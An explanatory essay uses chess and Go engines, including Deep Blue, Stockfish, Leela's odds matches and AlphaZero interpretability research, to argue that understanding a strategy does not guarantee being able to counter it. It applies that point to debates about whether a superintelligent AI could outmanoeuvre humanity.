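# Chess and Go engines as evidence that an understandable strategy can still be unbeatable

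## What does it mean to lose to a strategy one can understand?

Chess and Go engines now play far better than any human. Strong players who study an engine's games afterwards can often explain why its moves worked, yet they keep losing to it. This bears on whether people could, in general, lose to an opponent whose plan they were fully able to understand. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human understanding has no upper limit, from which one might infer that no machine could ever outmanoeuvre us. Chess and Go can be used to test that inference because the winner of each game is clear.

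### Kasparov and the pawn

On 10 February 1996, in Philadelphia, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played his first game against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. During the game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. Kasparov explained in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that the sacrifice broke up his pawn formation and opened the board. His pawns were loose and his king was somewhat exposed, so Deep Blue could probably win back the material and have the better position as well. Kasparov understood this immediately, but Deep Blue still won easily.

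Kasparov at first misunderstood why the machine had made the move. Chess programs of the time judged positions mainly by counting material, so he thought a computer would never give up a pawn for a long-term improvement in structure. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves on, so for the program the move was not a sacrifice. The following year, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov described the move as pure calculation that had coincided with human logic.

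Understanding did not save Kasparov's first game, but it helped him win the match against an engine that was still the weaker player overall. In one game he slightly changed the order of a well-known opening, so Deep Blue could not match the position with those in its database and played without a good plan. Over the last five games he tried to give it nothing concrete to calculate towards. He won the match 4–2, as Horgan reported in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. An improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in 1997, a loss that Friedel (2026) recalls from inside Kasparov's team in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Engines have grown much stronger since.

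### The games and the programs

Chess is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with sixteen pieces and wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so it cannot escape. Many games between good players end in a draw. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Both games are fully observed, meaning each side always sees the whole position. They are also closed, meaning the rules fix the possible moves and the winning conditions, and both sides know them.

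An engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go. Well-known engines include Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero in chess and KataGo in Go. During a game, an engine mostly searches. It considers a legal move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on for as long as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line of moves by how good it looks, then picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, a description of the machine, identifies two difficult choices programmers face: how to evaluate a position, and when to stop following one line and begin another.

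Some arithmetic shows why the second choice matters. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means examining 35 to the twelfth power, or about 3.4 billion billion, lines. In 1996 Deep Blue could look at more than 100 million positions a second, and at that speed examining every line would take roughly a thousand years. But once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it does not need to look at the other replies. With the moves examined in the best possible order, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the count to about 3.7 billion, or some 37 seconds of work. Real programs fall short of that ideal, but the method still works. *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov's later essay for the New York Review, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million possible moves a second.

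Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and counting stones is a poor way to judge who is ahead, so search of this kind never produced a strong Go program. Strong programs came from self-play, in which a program improves by playing very many games against itself. A neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, estimates which moves in a position deserve attention and who is likely to win. The program uses those estimates to guide its search, plays a game, and then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the moves the search chose and the result of the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned both games this way.

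When few pieces are left on the board, chess programs can look up the best move in an endgame tablebase instead of relying on estimates. A tablebase is a computed table that gives the best moves and the result under perfect play for every position it covers. Programmers build it by working backwards from every checkmate to the positions that lead to it by force. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including kings. Nobody has built one for the full game, so outside the tables the best engines are very strong, but nobody can prove that they are perfect.

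Players compare strength by Elo rating, a number that goes up with good results and down with bad ones. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the formula for a player's expected score $E$ is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

Equally rated players can each expect half a point per game. A player rated 200 points lower than their opponent can expect 0.24, and one rated 400 points lower about 0.09. Friedel puts the rating of today's chess engines at about 3600.

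### What "unbeatable" means

A beginner could in principle beat Stockfish by luck, so calling an engine unbeatable means that, under given conditions, a human's chance of winning is too small to count on. Those conditions include the time each side has, whether the two sides start equal, and how many games they play. The number of games matters because a player with a 1 per cent chance of winning each game has a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one of a hundred games, if the games are independent.

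Failing to win is also different from losing. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. Nobody can beat a perfect player, but a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

Elo ratings obscure this difference because they use only average scores. In the comments below Friedel's article, a reader suggested that a world champion with enough time might at least draw against the strongest engine. A commenter named Frederic replied that, according to one expert, a champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. If he lost the other nine, his average score would be 0.05, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points. One win and nineteen losses would give the same average, but the first record would be better for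 someone whose survival depended on not losing, because it avoids defeat in 10 per cent of games rather than 5. The expert's figure is an informal guess, but it is useful because it separates the chance of a draw from the chance of a win, and a claim that an opponent could *defeat* humanity depends on the chance of losing.

### Four abilities in one word

People say that a player "understands" a move when they mean quite different things. At least four abilities hide in the word:

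- **Predicting** the move: naming it before the opponent plays it.
- **Recognising** its strength: seeing that it is good when someone shows it.
- **Explaining** it afterwards: saying why it worked once it has worked. The name for this here is *after-the-fact comprehension*.
- **Producing** it: finding the move oneself, in one's own game, with the clock running.

Kasparov's response to the pawn sacrifice shows that predicting a move, recognising its strength, being able to produce it and explaining it are separate abilities. He did not predict the sacrifice, because he thought no computer would play it, but he recognised its strength at once. He could probably have produced it too, since he wrote that he might have offered the same pawn with the white pieces. He correctly explained why the move was good from the beginning, but only later why the machine chose it.

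Recognition can also fail, even among experts. Late in the same game, Deep Blue's king came under fierce attack, and the machine used two moves to chase a stray pawn. Deep Blue went on to win, but according to a Washington Examiner article from the following year, the experts were aghast at the moves because no human would have dared to give Kasparov two free moves in such a position.

Some of these abilities imply others. A player who could predict every move of an engine could also produce moves of that quality by asking what the engine would do in the same position. But being able to produce a move doesn't guarantee being able to predict it, as Kasparov found when he failed to foresee a move of a kind that he might have played himself. Perfect recognition would also be enough for production. A player who could reliably recognize the best move on sight, with no hint, could go through the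 thirty or forty legal moves and pick the right one. Strong players usually have a much weaker kind of recognition. They can find the reasons for a move once they know that a strong engine chose it, perhaps with the help of the moves that followed. After-the-fact comprehension requires even less, because the player already knows the result.

Countering a move is a separate ability from the four listed, and the dispute is over whether having any of those four also enables a player to do it.

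### From universal explainers to safety

Deutsch, who works at Oxford and helped to found the theory of quantum computing, uses the term *universal explainer* for a mind that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He believes that humans are such minds. An argument that we have nothing to fear from a cleverer strategist could start from there:

1. Humans are universal explainers.
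2. A plan that works does so for reasons that can be explained, so humans can understand any plan.
3. What humans can understand, they can counter.
4. So no intelligence could defeat humans by strategy alone.

Deutsch holds the first premise and argues for it. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) wondered whether a superintelligent alien might get no further in teaching us than a person would in teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that there is only one basic way to process information. Every general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough memory and time, and the human brain is such a computer, so another mind can outdo ours only in speed, memory and knowledge. People have been extending their speed and memory for thousands of years, beginning with language and writing, and Deutsch expects brain implants to extend them further.

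It follows that humans can understand any plan, though perhaps not quickly. In an interview with Patel, in *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that humans and AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or programs capable of every type of thinking that humans can do) have the same range, but that speed still sets limits. His example was the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. Some versions would take a human longer than the age of the universe to solve.

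In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch seems to conclude that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind" and that humans and AIs will stay equal "in every important sense". Haggstrom (2022) quotes the passage on his blog and finds it unconvincing, especially the last phrase. His doubt is reasonable, because two minds may be equal in what they could eventually understand while one of them thinks a thousand times faster. Whether that difference is important depends on what they are doing. It may hardly matter in a seminar, but it could decide a timed game.

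Countering a strategy is a further step beyond understanding it. Deutsch came closest to addressing that step when Harris asked about machines that think a million times faster than we do, so that one week of scheming gives them 20,000 years of thought. Deutsch replied that before they have done 20,000 years of thinking they will have done one year, and at that point they would like to take us along. While the distance is still small, "we can assimilate their ideas if they are better than ours", and persuade them if they are not. His answer describes a conversation and assumes that the gap opens slowly, that humans can use the same technology, and that the other side wants to be understood, whereas an opponent in a contest need not wait for anybody to catch up.

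Deutsch does not claim a guarantee either. When Harris asked whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge rules out the nightmare scenario, he said that none does, and that civilisation may not survive. The only guarantee, he said, is that it *can*. In a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), Deutsch called a runaway AI implausible because new knowledge takes experiments and experiments take time. But he also said that the most plausible route to disaster is a "slave revolt" by AGIs, which suggests he thinks other minds could beat us.

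Deutsch's followers can also stop short of claiming that people could counter whatever they understood. The essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, which draws on Deutsch and his populariser Brett Hall, concludes that a real AGI would be "a peer, not a pet". It recommends cooperation and warns that attempts to dominate thinking beings end in rebellion or collapse. But peers often defeat each other. According to the description of the podcast episode *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since he told Harris that humans are dangerous and that knowledge might need to be misused only once to end the whole project of humanity.

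The word "can" in the third premise may mean that a counter exists and that people would find it given enough time, knowledge and material. Deutsch's wider philosophy supports something like this, because he holds that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge. But that doesn't imply that every plan has a counter. In chess, some positions are lost against correct play, and a tablebase can prove it. "Can" may instead mean that people will find the counter before the plan succeeds. The conclusion needs this second reading, but Deutsch's own remarks count against it. Harris described two surgeons whose friend has appendicitis on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. The surgeons understand the disease completely but have no knife, and Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge on the island would be enough to save their friend.

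Engines are a counterexample only to the argument's third premise. If a strong player can explain how an engine wins and still cannot stop it, then understanding a strategy does not always let one counter it. Humans may still be universal explainers, and they may still be able to understand every plan. The conclusion may also be true, but the argument cannot establish it without the third premise.

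Human games already show that a player can lose to a strategy they understand. Club players lose to grandmasters whose plans are easy to follow afterwards, even though both are universal explainers. Engines add a much larger gap in skill and a complete record of the moves. They also show that the winner need not be a universal explainer, since Deep Blue could explain nothing. When Patel brought up AlphaZero, which had started from an almost blank network, and asked whether a similar program might find winning trades by itself, Deutsch said that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas that only a creative mind could have. If he is right, a narrow program's success in a closed game is weak evidence of what it could do outside it. But understanding a strategy still isn't enough to counter it on the board, and anyone who thinks it is enough elsewhere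 would have to explain why.

### Surprise with and without unknown facts

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways in which a person can fail to foresee an opponent's plan. He calls the milder one *Vingean unpredictability*, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and Arbital explains it with Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. So if you are not that good, you cannot predict all of its moves, though you may still be able to guess many of them, such as obvious recaptures.

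Predicting the result is much easier. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives Stockfish 17 as an example: a human cannot predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. A footnote addresses how this is possible when the rules are fully known. The rules settle which positions are won and which are lost, but no human has worked out all the consequences, and neither has Stockfish. The stronger player knows more of them, so a surprising move from that player is evidence of a consequence the weaker one missed.

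Surprise alone doesn't prove superiority. Arbital also allows for a program that searches possibilities humans handle badly and is hard to predict despite being less capable overall. Deep Blue fit this description quite well in 1996, when it astonished Kasparov in the first game but lost the match.

*Strong cognitive uncontainability* means that a person would not recognise a plan as effective even if shown it in advance, because the plan relies on facts the person does not know. Arbital's example is a reader in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This reader would see why running cold river water over surfaces in the house could work, but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they know nothing about electric motors or how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature.

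The example doesn't contradict Deutsch, because the 11th-century reader could presumably understand the machine as well as anyone after a few years of physics lessons. But the reader would not understand it in time. The example therefore weakens the argument at an earlier point than engines do, since people who need years of new science to understand a plan will not understand it during a conflict. Engines are not evidence about such plans, because a chess player who loses to Stockfish already knows every rule that Stockfish used.

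## How far ahead of the best humans are the engines?

For some years after Deep Blue's win in 1997, the best players could still compete with engines. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two shorter matches with other programs in 2003. The engines then pulled ahead quickly. In 2005 Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, drew one game against the chess machine Hydra and lost the other five. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat the engine Fritz in Bilbao, which many accounts call the last win by a leading player over a leading engine in a normal tournament game. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006, and matches on even terms between champions and engines largely stopped.

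Engines overtook the best humans later in Go than in chess, but they did it faster. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee was one of the most successful players in the game's history, and he won the fourth game after AlphaGo misjudged a position. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

Humans who have played engines on even terms since then have mostly hoped for draws. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match between an early version of Leela and Tang, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) who excels at very fast chess. Tang lost every game in the earlier phases, then drew three of eight games in which each side had one minute. All three draws involved fortresses, which are positions that the stronger side cannot break into.

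### What the ratings predict

In January 2025, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* put Stockfish and Leela above 3600 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2833. In November 2026, Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке* gave the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, a rating of 2710 and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, 2782. So the gap between the engines and the best humans is around 800 points, and for a player 800 points behind, the Elo formula gives

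$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{800/400}} = \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.0099$$

That is about one point from a hundred games, which could mean two draws and 98 losses. The expert whose guess appeared below Friedel's article was more hopeful. He guessed one draw in ten games, but for a champion with unlimited time.

The calculation treats two separate rating lists as one. FIDE calculates human ratings from games between humans, and engine testers calculate engine ratings from games between engines, so only differences within a list are meaningful. A tester could add 300 points to every engine without changing any prediction about games between engines, yet the predicted score of a human against Stockfish would fall sharply. Putting both lists on a common scale would require games between humans and engines, and strong humans now play very few of those on even terms.

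An engine's rating can depend heavily on which rating list is used. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) calculated the engine's performance rating, the rating at which its results would have been expected, from one set of handicap games. The result was 2614 using the opponents' FIDE ratings for slow games, 2582 using their FIDE ratings for fast games, 2860 using their Lichess ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com ratings, a range of 454 points.

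Games between engines also differ from games between humans. The vast majority end in draws, according to the Hindustan Times article *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), so organisers of engine matches start many games from openings that favour one side. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes one such match in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. The organisers put the most unbalanced openings last, and Stockfish pulled away from Leela in the last thirty games to win 53–47. A rating from such matches partly measures how well an engine exploits a favourable opening or survives an unfavourable one, and is weak evidence of how often a human would make mistakes against it.

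### An amateur with an extra queen

Odds games are another way to measure the gap. The stronger side starts with fewer pieces, and the handicap needed to make the results even shows how much stronger that side is. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full army without the king is worth 39.

In 2023 the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed, as he describes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*. He used the strongest setting on Lichess, which gave Stockfish one second per move. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. On even terms, the Elo formula would give him about one chance in 1.3 million. He thought his real chance was even lower, and about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

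With an extra queen he won easily, losing only one of ten games, when he blundered his own queen. He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. At the start he had 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

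When Stockfish gave up two bishops, he won two games out of four. Rook odds were far harder, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. He lost about twenty games before he got a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win. The extra rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so he was effectively playing the opening with equal forces. By the time his rook could come into play, he had usually lost most of his lead. He also played a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

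These are small samples, and four games are too few to show that two bishops make an even match. The queen result is clearer, and titotal took it to show that a large enough advantage in resources can beat a large advantage in skill. He then applied this to a conflict between humans and AI.

But a handicap is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who said a knight is worth about 1000 rating points when the weaker player is around international-master level. In Kaufman's own games with students, a knight was worth perhaps 600 points to players rated 1800. He guessed 50 points for an average eight-year-old, because children at that level lose pieces by accident all the time.

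### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish is a poor test of how well an engine can play when it is a queen down. Like most engines, it searches on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so it rates a trap as a bad move if a single hard-to-find reply refutes it. When every move loses against correct play, it tends to choose the one that loses most slowly, even if a human opponent would find the resulting position easy to win.

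An engine that assumes perfect replies can choose a move that is less likely to beat a human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move gives the engine a 2 per cent chance of beating a certain human. A trap loses at once if the human finds the right reply, which happens 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise the game becomes even, and the engine has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The trap therefore wins 15 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5), but the engine still plays the quiet move.

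The Leela developers first dealt with this through a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, credits a developer known as Naphthalin with the idea of using it for odds games. Sadler (2024), who commentated on an early match, explains in *GM David Navara* that in odds games the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension. Already a knight down, Leela often gave away pawns as well, to gain time or to restrict its opponent's pieces.

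At first this was not enough to beat a top grandmaster. In March 2024 David Navara played ten fast games with an extra knight and won 7–3. He had prepared by playing through more than 250 games, and he followed five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He then cut his own time. He won both games at five minutes plus three seconds per move, but lost one and drew the other at three minutes plus one second.

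Later that year the developers changed the network itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they had Leela, with contempt switched on, play at knight odds against another engine that imitated strong human players. They then continued training Leela's network on those games, so its estimates of who would win came from games against an opponent that made humanlike mistakes. In an unofficial match at fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move, the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. In December 2024 it beat Awonder Liang 9½–4½. Liang's rating was almost identical to Navara's, so comparing their matches gives a fair idea of how much the training added.

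It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from exploiting human weaknesses. One commenter on *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) argued that the network plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and would probably do less well against other engines. Kaufman, who tunes the odds programs, disagreed. He wrote that a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. In the team's tests, the odds networks did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thought they would also do better against traditional engines, but by a smaller margin.

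The result titotal got with an extra queen no longer shows what engines can do. At a rating of about 1100, titotal won nine games out of ten. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that a human now needs to be close to international-master strength to break even in blitz with the same advantage. Part of the difference may come from the clock, since blitz usually gives each player three to five minutes.

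### Elite players at blitz speed

At three minutes plus two seconds per move, the best players in the world lose to Leela even when it starts without a knight. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman reported that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, had lost 8½–½ over nine games in January 2025.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, tried the same handicap in May. According to Kaufman's account, quoted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025), Nakamura had planned to play three games. He won the first, lost the next two and decided to continue until he won again. He never did, and after sixteen games he had one win, two draws and thirteen losses. Other players from the world's top fifty had done worse, scoring 4 per cent without a win in 80 earlier games against the same version.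 Kaufman thought Nakamura might have done somewhat better if he had prepared openings, talked less and not resigned some games early.

At the end of June, Nakamura took a rook handicap instead, at the same speed, and had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. He lost 9½–4½, with two wins and five draws. He had expected the larger handicap to help more. He drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, in which Leela started without its queen.

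In March 2026 the Leela team offered a $300 prize to the first titled player to come out ahead over thirty consecutive games at "queen for knight". Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight, a difference of six points by the usual count. At first each player had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86 per cent in 300 games against masters and a grandmaster. The organisers then added one second per move, and more than 400 games followed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, finishing 20–14 ahead after a losing first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 32–25, and hardly anyone else came close. The team then opened a new challenge in which Leela gives up both knights, and predicted that it would again take a player of about Xiong's class to win.

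Beating Leela in the March games took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move added over a minute to a three-minute game. Leela often steered towards blocked positions, where the human had to give back material to make progress. Many players then failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead. ArnieChipmunk, an amateur who beat Leela at knight odds after several failed attempts, reports that even an ending with three extra passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) took him dozens of moves to win.

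Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, doubted in *Queen for Knight challenge* that such games prove much, because dumb errors come too easily at these speeds. He asked for games of thirty minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for a small prize, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He accepted that the engine's performance rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. He also said that the humans lost partly because they blundered and partly because they were gradually outplayed, and that at full queen odds the human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

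### What more thinking time changes

Whittington's objection is fair, but by then the team had already tested slower games too. The table shows results at knight odds against the trained network, from the fastest games to the slowest.

| Player | Time for the human | Games | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 9 | 6% |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 16 | 12.5% |
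| Liang, December 2024 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 10 | 20% |
| Liang, December 2024 | slower, starting at 10 minutes + 5 seconds | 4 | 62.5% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 18 | 17% |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 8 | 56% |

Liang's match is the best comparison because the same person played at both speeds. The rules let him ask to change the time limit after every pair of games (Kaufman, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). He lost none of the four slower games but won none of the ten fast ones. However, four games is a very small sample, and Lenderman did badly with even more time.

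Joel Benjamin's match against Leela was the first at knight odds with a classical time limit, the slow kind used in serious tournaments. Benjamin, a former US champion, was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match. He was 60 when he played Leela, and his rating had fallen from a peak of 2620 to 2473. He had an hour plus thirty seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He won 4½–3½, with two wins, five draws and one loss.

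Benjamin's only two wins came in the first two games, in blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, according to VnExpress. In the fifth game he missed a move and lost a piece. He then protected his lead, twice accepting a draw by repetition when he was ahead in material. After the first day, the team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, which raised its usual thinking time from about a second to a second and a half. Leela scored better from then on, but Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence. Copeland reported in *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin* that Benjamin lost 2½–1½ to the engine Komodo in 2017 at smaller odds, which included several free moves at the start of the first game.

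The largest test at slow speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Seventeen players rated from 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela, starting each game with an extra rook. They had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds per move and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on home computers, played up to twelve games at once and moved at blitz speed. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Against titled players, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3.

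A player who starts a rook ahead should win with correct play. The humans in Jerusalem therefore had a winning strategy at the start of every game, and strong players know its outline, which is much like Navara's rules. The humans still lost more than half the games. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, obvious blunders rarely decided these losses. The positions stayed so complicated that players eventually missed something a master can usually spot with enough time.

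No human won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, while some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Lichess calculates this figure from Stockfish's evaluations of the player's moves. The winners' scores are high partly because moves count as inaccurate when they throw away winning chances, and someone who starts with a won game and wins it has usually thrown away few. The losing scores are more informative, because they show that a player could start a rook up, play mostly good moves and still lose.

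The same report uses these games to estimate the value of thinking time. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds, against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. In Jerusalem it was 2321, so the report puts the difference at about 600 points. But many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's result look worse than it was. Against the titled players alone, its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate of 500 for chess without odds.

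Over a sixty-move game, the slow limit gives each player about two hours, 24 times as long as the five minutes or so allowed in blitz. A gain of 500 to 600 points is therefore roughly 110 to 130 points for each doubling of time. Kaufman's separate guess for Nakamura, about 200 points for three times as long, gives a similar rate. Only the humans got extra time in these matches, and the gain would be smaller against an opponent that also used extra time.

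For the very best players, a fair handicap in blitz seems to be more than a rook, since Nakamura lost with one, but at classical speed it may be less than a knight. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in classical games a player rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds. A player rated 2800 could therefore expect to score about 76 per cent with an extra knight. The knight figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten slow games, Benjamin's eight and two in Jerusalem that Leela won.

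The break-even figure also fits the engine ratings. If a knight is worth about 1000 points at that level, an engine that breaks even with a 2600 player while giving knight odds would be rated around 3600 on the human scale. Kaufman may have drawn on games against engines when he valued the knight, so this can't count as independent confirmation.

Extra time did not bring any human in these matches close to winning without a handicap. At 110 to 130 points per doubling, closing an 800-point gap would take six or seven more doublings, or more than a hundred hours of thought for one game. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue that far, and people get tired. Kaufman thinks that even the knight-odds network, with suitable settings, would win every game of ordinary chess against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. That is far fewer draws than the two in a hundred that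 the ratings suggest. Both estimates are based on few recent games, but both give the human almost no chance of winning.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, each worth roughly one free move. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him. An informal estimate from 2023 was that KataGo, running on an ordinary home computer, could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. That estimated lead is roughly the gap that traditionally separated the highest professional rank from the lowest, which was about three stones.

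KataGo reached this level with little training aimed at weaker opponents. In some of its self-play games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides were given this information. The stronger side learned to prefer positions where a shallow search goes wrong, and the weaker side learned to keep the game simple. But because the same network played both sides, tricks that worked too well soon stopped working, so KataGo learned general ways to use an advantage in calculation and had little chance to learn the specific mistakes humans make. A network trained on human errors, as Leela's was, might be able to give more handicap stones than KataGo can.

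## Do strong players understand the engines' moves?

Losing to an engine counts against the idea that understanding protects people, but only if the losers understood what beat them. After going through the game, strong players usually say they understand why they lost, but people can find reasons for almost anything in hindsight. Researchers have looked for better evidence by studying the neural networks of chess engines and by testing whether grandmasters could find an engine's moves in positions they had not seen before.

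### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it could have learned to evaluate positions in a way no human would recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether it had.

AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers and passes the list through 20 layers, each of which changes it. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of many human concepts in each one, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. Some of the concepts came from the part of Stockfish 8 that scores positions, and the researchers programmed 116 more themselves. For each layer, they then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to estimate a concept's value. If such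 a simple formula is accurate on new positions, the network has probably already computed most of what the concept requires.

The probes detected many concepts accurately in the trained network but did badly on the untrained one. The researchers also tried to reproduce the network's estimate of who would win using only the difference in piece counts. The weight given to each type of piece settled close to the value that beginners learn. Material influenced the network's estimates early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important later.

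So AlphaZero learned much of what human players know. But a probe only shows that the network contains this information, and the network may not use it to choose moves. Most of the human concepts appeared in the first ten layers, after which the probes stopped improving. The later layers may be choosing the move, or they may be using concepts the researchers did not test for. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that finds recurring patterns without human labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) likewise found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Their accuracy was up to 85 per cent in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones.

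Before seeing the other results, Kramnik, a chess player and one of McGrath's co-authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of its training. He concluded that the weakest version misjudged material and the next mainly misjudged attacks on the king. The researchers' calculations also showed AlphaZero learning about material before king safety, which gives his explanations independent support. However, even the strongest version he studied had completed only about an eighth of the full training, and its play may have been easier to explain than the finished program's.

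### Looking for ideas that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack, then tried to teach it to grandmasters.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which produces one preferred line of moves in each position and many inferior ones. After every move in a line, each layer of the network holds a list of numbers, $z$. The researchers looked for a list of weights, $v$, that gives a higher total along the preferred line than along an inferior one:

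$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the lists after $t$ moves of the preferred and inferior lines, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Keeping $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, small pushes most of the weights to zero, so $v$ picks out only a few features of the position. If the method works, $v$ stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared each preferred line with several inferior ones that branched off at different moves, which made it harder for a meaningless $v$ to fit by chance.

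Each $v$ was a candidate concept, but most were not useful. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

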